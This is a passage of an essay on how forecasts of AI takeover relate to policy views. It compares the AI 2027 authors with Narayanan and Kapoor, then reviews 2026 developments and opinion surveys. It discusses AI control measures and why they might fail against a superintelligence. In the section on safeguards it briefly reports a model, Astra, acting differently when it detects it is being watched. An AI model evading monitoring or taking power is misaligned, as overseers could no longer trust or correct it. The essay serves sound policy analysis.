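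Someone with the same threat model could instead choose, as he does, to trade some extra risk for speed. A person can think AI might kill everyone, regard that as a disaster, and still judge the benefits worth the risk.

His view of disempowerment is different because he denies that the outcome is bad in itself. Someone could accept all five of Carlsmith's forecasts and reject only the sixth premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who sees no harm in losing control would not consider a peaceful takeover a threat, and would understandably reject policies meant to prevent it.

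Barnett also disagrees with many safety researchers about what will happen. He doubts that AI systems will pretend to share human values until they are strong enough to attack. He worries more that humans and AI systems with different aims will lack reasons to compromise and will fight. That concern is close to Salib and Goldstein's, and it leads him to put laws and institutions that keep the peace ahead of perfect alignment. He can leave a peaceful loss of human control out of his calculation, but he still needs to estimate how likely AI systems are to take power by force.

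## What the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology agree on

People's forecasts about AI don't determine which policies they want. In November 2025, two groups with sharply different forecasts published a joint list of policies. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen expect AI to transform the world within about a decade and fear that people will lose control of it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the change to take several decades, and they worry much more about what people will do with AI than about AI taking over.

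### Two forecasts

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over research at AI companies, and progress then speeds up enormously. The group recalls in *AI 2040* that it expected the race between companies to end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

The Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world a great deal but slowly. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar lag with AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults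 used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests and then missed two thirds of real cases.

The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. One survey found that 76 per cent of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, even though hospitals may be slow to buy AI tools. The group also thinks its forecast depends mainly on AI companies, the government and the armed forces, all of which it considers fast adopters.

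Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny that a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe. They call the risk "speculative", meaning that research might yet show it to be zero, as when astronomers ruled out a collision with the asteroid YR4 after putting the chance at about 2 per cent. The AI Futures Project replies that this is no reason to give the risk less attention. In early March 2020 nobody had proved that the new coronavirus would spread everywhere as it had in Wuhan, but governments would have been wise to act on their best guess.

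### Whether each view is a tight bundle

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each forecast belongs to a worldview, "a tight bundle" of assumptions, vocabulary, readings of the evidence, predictions and perhaps values that reinforce one another. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they warn that anyone who mixes parts of the two worldviews may contradict themselves. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything.

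Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that there was no reason to expect evolution on the African savannah to have given humans the best possible forecasting skills. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never meant biological ability. In their view, human ability includes tools, so better AI also makes the people who use it better forecasters.

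The bundle helps explain why such debates make little progress, but its parts are easier to separate than the metaphor suggests. In the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that their arguments about the economy hardly overlap with their arguments about safety, so a reader can consistently accept one set and doubt the other. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, agreed that AI would affect jobs slowly but thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's worldview but argues that their policy conclusions may be correct, because an abnormal technology makes it even more important not to slow down defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

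So the link between these beliefs is mostly association, the weakest of the four senses in which a threat model can support a policy. People tend to hold the beliefs together, but they can drop some and keep the rest.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting dangerous AI capabilities to a few actors, for example through export controls, licences or a ban on open weights. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it might help to contain a superintelligence, because governments can monitor a handful of developers. But if AI is a normal technology, the main dangers come from people who use it to commit terrorism, gain a monopoly or undermine democracy, and concentrating control makes some of those dangers worse. They do not think a compromise can remove this conflict between the policies that suit each view.

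They also doubt that nonproliferation would work. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and training costs keep falling, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce it. If everyone relied on a few models, one flaw could affect everyone, just as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And a society that had counted on secrecy would be badly prepared if someone stole a model's weights.

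Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, which they divide into four kinds of measure. They call three of these "no regret" policies because they would help however AI develops. Under these policies, governments can strengthen society in general, for example by protecting the free press. They can also build up knowledge and expertise, and add specific defences such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

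The fourth kind of policy includes open models, more competition and several regulators in place of one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these measures might make a superintelligence harder to control. They cautiously recommend them anyway, and want governments to be ready to change course. Their forecast clearly matters here, because someone who expected superintelligence soon would have a strong reason to reject these policies.

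*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) argues that nonproliferation can buy a few months at most, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. Nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and the paper argues that AI has no such physical bottleneck. Supporters of a halt would point to advanced chips, which few companies can make. The estimate of a few months is also a better argument against withholding finished models than against a halt, because followers may quickly copy what a leader has done without being able to advance as fast if the leaders stopped.

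### How the joint essay came about

In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre in Washington. The participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement, and the five others revised it until it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

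Much of the agreement comes from distinguishing AI before and after "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. All six call AI a normal technology until such systems arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the world would not be normal at all if anyone built and deployed them within a decade, but they don't expect this to happen. Even Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen thought strong AGI would probably come after 2029, with median forecasts of 2030, 2035 and 2033.

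They agreed on these policies:

- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test models during training and at the end of it.
- Whistleblowers should have stronger protection, and outside safety researchers should have legal safe harbours.
- Governments should hire enough technical experts to follow what the industry is doing.
- Present AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies and government decisions.
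- Governments should watch for rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret.
- AI should generally spread through the economy, partly because defenders can learn to use it.

The two groups want some of the same policies for different reasons. Kokotajlo and his colleagues fear a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve one another. Narayanan and Kapoor expect real-world bottlenecks to prevent one, but they think secrecy would stop the public and governments from overseeing powerful companies.

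### Whether safeguards can work without alignment

All six authors agree that nobody has solved alignment, that tests often miss misaligned behaviour, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also want safeguards that would work even if alignment failed, but they disagree about how long such safeguards could keep working.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a chain in which greater capability gives AI systems more power, which leads to a loss of human control. They would break it at the first step by keeping capable systems from gaining much power. Engineers already have many ways to do this, such as giving a system only the access its task requires, making its actions reversible, installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically, and having simpler, more reliable systems monitor it. In the 2025 guide they write that control without alignment "doesn't even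 seem particularly hard".

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that control can work for weaker systems. In one version of their scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive because it gives people more time. But they expect control to fail against systems far more capable than people. The AI Futures Project compares ordinary computer security with espionage. A good password is enough against most criminals, but an intelligence agency facing a hostile state also has to make sure that its own staff are not enemy spies. Ordinary security relies on the defender's tools being trustworthy, but a misaligned superintelligence would be one of those tools.

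The AI Futures Project grants that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism depends on the premise that AI will not be much more capable than people assisted by AI. So their disagreement about safeguards is largely about how capable AI will become, which is part of the threat model.

The incidents of 2026 give some support to both AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology. Better engineering might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But Narayanan and Kapoor rely on auditing and monitoring as two of their main safeguards, and these become less informative when a model behaves differently because it detects that people are watching, as OpenAI's Astra did.

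### Why the cheap measures are shared

A robust policy does well under several conflicting views of the future. Whether a policy is robust depends partly on its cost, as some invented numbers show. Let *p* be the risk of takeover, *L* the loss it would cause, *f* the fraction of the risk that a measure removes, and *d* the cost of the measure. The measure is worthwhile when

*p* > *d* / (*fL*).

Suppose that *L* is 100, that one person puts the risk at 2 per cent, and that another puts it at 40 per cent.

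| Measure | Cost | Gain at 2% risk | Gain at 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, which removes a twentieth of the risk | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2 |
| A halt, which removes half of the risk | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| A limit on the number of developers, which removes a tenth of the risk but makes an equally bad dictatorship one percentage point more likely | 1 | 0.2 | 4 |

Incident reporting is worthwhile if the risk of takeover is above 1 per cent, so both people should support it, even though one puts the risk twenty times as high as the other. They disagree about the halt because it is worthwhile only above 10 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all such probabilities, but supporting incident reporting doesn't require a precise one. They would want it even if the risk of takeover were zero, because reports also reveal ordinary accidents and misuse.

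The limit on developers costs nothing to carry out in this example, but it increases the danger of dictatorship, and that alone is enough to divide the two people. Two sides can therefore disagree about an inexpensive measure if it increases the danger that one of them fears more. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor would still object to nonproliferation if it were easy to enforce, and people who fear a takeover may object to open weights even though publishing a model costs almost nothing.

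Other researchers have searched for robust policies more systematically. For *AI Preparedness*, the European think tank CFG asked evaluators how more than forty proposals would perform in five futures, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI systems automate their own improvement. CFG selected twenty. Some of these are also in the joint essay, such as hiring AI experts into government, but others include expanding Europe's computing infrastructure and training European models at a "CERN for AI". CFG was looking for measures that would strengthen Europe's position in every future, so its list is robust to uncertainty about how AI will develop but still depends on that goal. Someone whose main goal was to prevent an AI takeover could consider the same five futures and reject more computing power in most of them.

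Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They therefore require every measure to have small downsides or clear benefits even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely. Each measure must also not disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. One recommendation is to develop technology to verify agreements between countries that do not trust each other.

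### What 2026 did to the predictions

The joint essay's six writers expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In mathematics, that expectation proved wrong within a year. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, along with many others, using an average of about three hours of computing on each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189*. Soon afterwards Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long and has been validated in the proof-checking language Lean, according to the New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

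Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly point out that mathematics does not depend on experiments. Their original argument for slow scientific progress concerned fields where knowledge comes from experiments on people or organisations, such as drug testing and economic policy, and these proofs are little evidence about those fields. They had also written that a technical breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, since they expect even fast progress to have slow effects. As of May 2026, economic growth was average and American unemployment was below 5 per cent, as they had expected.

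Their prediction about forecasting has fared less well. *AI and Its Consequences* gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would outperform most trained people by the end of November 2026. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that no AI had won before, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that, in a separate comparison, ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap in spring 2025 had been 20 points.

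Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not forecast meaningfully better than trained humans, especially humans in teams, so a tie is compatible with their prediction. A tie also fits their suggestion that good forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. But *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that ordinary further gains remain possible. After AI's rapid improvement, a modest further gain would be enough to refute their prediction.

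The most important dispute is about AI research. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology newsletter, August 2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars to spend and six days to work. The researchers who had written the papers judged the agents' versions and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, left more than half of their budget for AI services unspent and ignored explicit instructions. The sample was small, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written papers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their well-known position could have influenced the study, so they recruited collaborators who did not all share it.

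AI as Normal Technology doubts that faster work on easily checked tasks will lead to explosive progress, because the slowest part of a project limits how fast the whole project can go. If AI does half of the work a hundred times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the project goes only about twice as fast. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast is compatible with this view, but it is also what one would expect early in an intelligence explosion.

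The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew the second conclusion in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), citing METR's three months inside Anthropic and AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check. He had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years.

Meanwhile, the two groups have moved further apart on drastic policies. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026) that he still expected the transformation to take decades, and his May essay with Kapoor argued against extraordinary intervention. In July, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommended that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, all AI research would become public and dozens of companies could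 catch up with the leaders. This is far more transparency than the joint essay proposed, and it would address part of Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentrated power. But the plan depends on a joint system of regulation with China, which Alexander calls its linchpin in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* said the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed.

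### Two researchers who disagree about pausing now

In November 2026 Kokotajlo discussed these questions with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Their host, Patel, had planned a debate but found that they agreed about a lot. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent, and Erdil put it at 10 to 20 per cent. Erdil was less convinced that AI systems could keep speeding up research with a fixed supply of chips and data. Both thought even Erdil's estimate was high enough that the world needed a serious plan. But Erdil thought it was too early to pause, while Kokotajlo thought people would probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless companies slowed down substantially.

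Their forecasts could explain this difference, but only together with other beliefs. Suppose Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 15 per cent and Kokotajlo puts it at 50, and both expect half of all such explosions to end in takeover. Their risks of takeover are then 7.5 and 25 per cent. The halt in the table above is worthwhile when the risk is over 10 per cent, so it would be worthwhile for Kokotajlo but not for Erdil. If both expected four explosions in five to end in takeover, the risks would be 12 and 40 per cent, and both should support the halt. In fact, they also disagreed about how well powerful AI systems would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that present systems mostly seem nice.

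Support for a pause also depends on timing. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040. Someone with that forecast might want a pause eventually but prefer to wait until the danger is closer, particularly if governments could sustain one for only a few years. The headline of the published discussion suggests another reason to wait: if people paused now, they "still won't understand what's at stake". A person could accept that claim about public opinion at any level of fear.

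### Whether the shared policies are too weak to matter

One objection to this common ground is that the measures are too weak for anyone to oppose. In the example above, incident reporting lowers a 40 per cent risk only to 38 per cent. Anyone who believes the risk is that large should want to do more, and Kokotajlo and Larsen evidently did, since they published their plan for a long delay eight months after the joint essay.

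Common ground can also be too general to guide anyone. In RAND's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity can benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful agency while living alongside AI systems, and rival powers remain stable enough for people to build the institutions this requires. Kokotajlo and Narayanan could both accept these conditions and still disagree about policy. Kokotajlo could say that stability requires a deal to delay superintelligence, and Narayanan could say that meaningful agency requires keeping governments from deciding who may build AI. The two conditions are useful mainly as tests that each side can apply to the other's plan.

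The objection is less convincing against the joint essay's particular policies, because small measures can add up. Ten measures that each removed a twentieth of the remaining risk would together lower a 40 per cent risk to about 24 per cent. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because audits, incident reports and whistleblowers often reveal the same problems.

At least one of the shared policies is also quite demanding. The joint essay's six writers do not want present AI systems to run technology companies or data centres, but note that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to automate their own research as fast as possible. A strict law against handing control of that research to AI might restrain the companies more than the waiting periods in Amodei's proposal. However, the six writers do not propose such a law, and they may find it harder to agree on enforcement than on the principle.

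Modest measures can also make drastic ones possible. Governments cannot enforce a pause without experts and ways to verify compliance, and Fist, Khan and colleagues warn that their preferred form of pacing will be impossible without preparation. Information may also change people's minds, as METR's work inside Anthropic helped to change Patel's. Opponents of a halt therefore have a reason to be cautious about even modest measures, because Narayanan and Kapoor fear that governments will keep demanding more power as AI advances. They ask supporters of strong intervention to specify where they would stop.

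In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor could find no concrete federal action in the United States even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, all measures that both sides support. They argued that if governments cannot manage these, there is little hope for more radical measures. The shared measures would also leave the hardest decision open. If inspectors discovered a secret intelligence explosion, both groups would want it made public, but they have not agreed on whether the government should then stop it.

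## What surveys show about fear of AI and support for policies

Kokotajlo and Narayanan have spent years thinking about AI, so their beliefs may fit together better than most people's. Surveys can show whether people who fear an AI takeover tend to favour particular policies, although this would show only an association. There is little direct evidence. Several studies have asked the same people about AI's dangers and about policy, but usually in broad terms. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, people rated whether AI was an opportunity or a risk to society and whether it required regulation. No study seems to have asked people how likely misaligned AI is to take over and compared their answers with their views on a halt, a single national project, open weights and legal rights for AI systems.

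### What the polls of autumn 2026 can show

Recent American polls have found widespread fear of AI and support for slowing its development. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. About a week later, an AP-NORC poll found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

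These totals do not show that the same people hold both views, because the two polls had different respondents. Even if the same people had answered both questions and the totals were unchanged, the share who held both views could be anywhere from 37 to 64 per cent.

| Share holding both views | "Too fast" among the concerned | "Too fast" among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 51% | 100% |
| 47% | 64% | 64% |
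| 64% | 88% | 0% |

In the top row, people who fear for human survival are less likely than others to think AI is moving too fast. That is hard to believe, but the totals alone cannot rule it out.

People also have other reasons to want AI to slow down. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, so if he said AI should slow down, it would be hard to tell which fear was the reason.

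The Quinnipiac totals are more informative because the same people answered all the questions. In that poll, 73 per cent were concerned about human survival. To allow time for safety evaluations, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems, and another 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down. At least half of all adults must therefore be concerned and also want companies to slow down or stop. But 86 per cent supported compulsory safety standards, even if these slowed development, so at least about half of the 27 per cent who did not express concern must support the standards too.

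Small focus groups in July and August 2026 also fit the earlier finding that people with very different forecasts can agree on measures with few drawbacks. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), people supported six measures, including government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. However, Engagious was testing messages in favour of regulation, which may have made the measures sound attractive.

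Concern about human survival is also broader than fear of power-seeking AI. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) comes closer to measuring fear of power-seeking AI. Most Americans in that poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, yet the public wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

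### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, about 15 per cent of those it contacted. Some respondents estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The median was 5 per cent among others who answered a version that did not mention loss of control.

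*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) also reports what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make the surveyed researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress. AI Impacts told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so worries about rivals who ignore a slowdown should not explain the disagreement.

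These results are again separate totals, but they limit how many of the more worried researchers could have wanted slower progress. About 51 per cent of the researchers who answered the question about loss of control put the risk at 10 per cent or more. If the people who answered each question were similar, at least 30 per cent of this more worried group did not want slower progress. They may not have been thinking of power-seeking, though. When researchers judged how likely AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits, taking actions to attain power was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not.

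For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who worked on AI or studied it at graduate level, a tenth of those invited. Field asked them when AGI should be built: never, "eventually, but not soon", soon, or as fast as possible. Respondents who wanted it sooner tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was at least 0.25 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), which Field counts among the strongest in the survey.

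Respondents also rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and those who wanted it never to be built averaged 1.8. Field found that such beliefs form two clusters: views of AI as a controllable tool and views of it as an uncontrollable agent. The second cluster resembles the power-seeking threat model, since it includes the belief that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

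This is probably the best evidence that experts who hold something like the threat model want AI to arrive later. But wanting it later doesn't commit them to a particular policy. Someone who wants AGI "eventually, but not soon" might favour a treaty, national regulation, or a voluntary slowdown by companies.

People who take the danger very seriously can also have different priorities. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the views of 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. Yet 43 of them wanted their community to put more resources into preventing humans from using AI to seize power. On average, the 59 leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting in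 more.

The survey questions were about the community's own resources, so these answers do not show which laws respondents wanted. Some may have thought that work on misaligned AI was important but already had enough money. A commenter also objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and had recommended essays about human takeovers. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which essays were prominent.

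### The closest study of the public

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements on a scale from 1 to 7. One statement was "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and the other three were that robots or AIs may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations. Each person's perceived risk was the average of their four ratings.

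The same people rated three statements about slowing AI development and three about bans. The bans covered AGI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI. Perceived risk correlated with support for slowing down (0.60) and for bans (0.64). These are strong correlations for an opinion survey, and they held up fairly well when the researchers controlled for demographics, exposure to AI, and trust in governments, companies and AI itself.

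However, someone who gave the extinction statement a 1 and the other three a 7 would have a perceived risk score of 5.5, well above the average of 4.56. That person might want to slow AI down because of fraud or unemployment. The index of support for bans also mixes different concerns, because some people may oppose sentient AI for the AI's own sake. The study therefore shows that people who expect harm from AI tend to want restrictions, but not how much of that support is due to fear of takeover.

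People can also fear more than one kind of harm from AI at once. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in total and found that headlines about catastrophe did not draw attention away from AI's present harms. So a person who becomes afraid of extinction may still want regulation mainly for other reasons.

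### Three explanations of the correlation

A correlation like the one Bullock and colleagues found could arise in three ways:

- Fear of AI makes people want restrictions.
- A common cause, such as distrust of AI companies, produces both the fear and the wish for restrictions.
- People who already want restrictions come to believe in a danger that would justify them.

Experiments can test whether fear changes what people want. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises one from a master's dissertation at Oxford. The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read a frightening article, a hopeful one or a mixture. All three articles described both misuse of AI and loss of control. The frightening article raised both perceived risk and support for a six-month pause the most. Among its readers, 9 per cent rated existential risk "extremely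 high", compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

The results for a federal AI regulator were different. All three articles raised support for one, and the hopeful article, which frightened people least, raised it at least as much as the frightening one. Johanna attributes this partly to the hopeful article's readers being more confident that regulation would work. An argument from an estimate of risk to a policy needs the premise that the policy would work, among others, so it makes sense that fear alone did not determine people's answers. Johanna advises some caution about the findings. Each group read only one article, so something other than its tone may have affected the results.

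*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support for legal requirements depended largely on whether people thought current EU regulation was adequate. So two people with the same fear could disagree about a new law because one thinks the current rules are enough.

Evidence about another risk, AI's effect on the environment, also suggests that beliefs can affect policy preferences. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some of their 2,142 American participants a positive account of that effect, which made them more optimistic about it and less supportive of regulation. But policy views can also change in other ways. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, an experiment with 1,041 British adults, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) found that using generative AI increased support for progressive social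 policy without making people feel more at risk.

We learn little about policy from some attempts to change people's minds about AI's dangers. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four articles and found no clear effect on their beliefs, perhaps because the sample was small. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after Soares spoke at Harvard. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose only from 93 to 96 per cent, but it had little room to rise. Kestin and Soares had no control group and did not ask about any particular policy.

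In July, warnings from the heads of AI companies did not persuade conservatives in Engagious's focus groups that AI could cause a catastrophe. In August, the firm made catastrophe more plausible to new groups by telling them about the Hugging Face incident, which horrified many of them. But the July groups had supported the six measures without being convinced of the danger, so fear of catastrophe was not the main reason for their support. Such fear may also be a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, while jobs and children had the most.

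Distrust could help explain both fear of AI and support for regulating it. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who thinks those leaders are reckless may expect a disaster and also want the government to restrain them. Distrust of government can go with pessimism too. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), those who doubted the government were especially likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

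The figures from Bullock and colleagues allow a rough test of whether distrust of companies explains the correlation between perceived risk and support for slowing down. Trust in the companies correlated at −0.39 with perceived risk and −0.41 with support for slowing down. If distrust were the only reason that perceived risk and support were correlated, their correlation would be the product of those two numbers, about 0.16. It was 0.60, so distrust of companies may explain part of the relationship, but probably not most of it.

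Other factors, such as a general dislike of new technology, could cause both fear of AI and support for restrictions. Some people also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. This tendency could have produced some of the correlation in the 2023 survey, because agreeing with any of the four statements about harm counted as fear, and agreeing with five of the six policy statements counted as support for restrictions.

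It is harder to find out whether people's preferences shape their beliefs. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay found signs of this in *Solution Aversion* (2014). Republicans in their study were more sceptical of climate science when the proposed remedy was government regulation than when it was free-market technology. Researchers could run an equivalent test for AI by proposing a halt to AI development to some people and voluntary standards to others, then asking both groups how likely they think an AI takeover is.

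The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico survey of 2,064 adults in September, soon after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and President Trump rejected the idea. Among people on the left, as judged by their 2024 presidential vote, 58 per cent wanted a pause, compared with 44 per cent on the right. On each side, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and 72 per cent of the left and 61 per cent of the right saw at least a moderate risk. This is only a hint that people don't mostly adjust their fears to suit their side's policy, since the right would then probably have been much less afraid than the left.

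That difference in fear is also too small to explain much of the disagreement about a pause. Suppose that seeing at least a moderate risk made someone 40 percentage points more likely to want a pause. The 11-point difference in fear would then account for only about 4 of the 14 points that separate the two sides. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it highly important to compete with countries such as China and to grow the American economy, which may be another reason for the disagreement.
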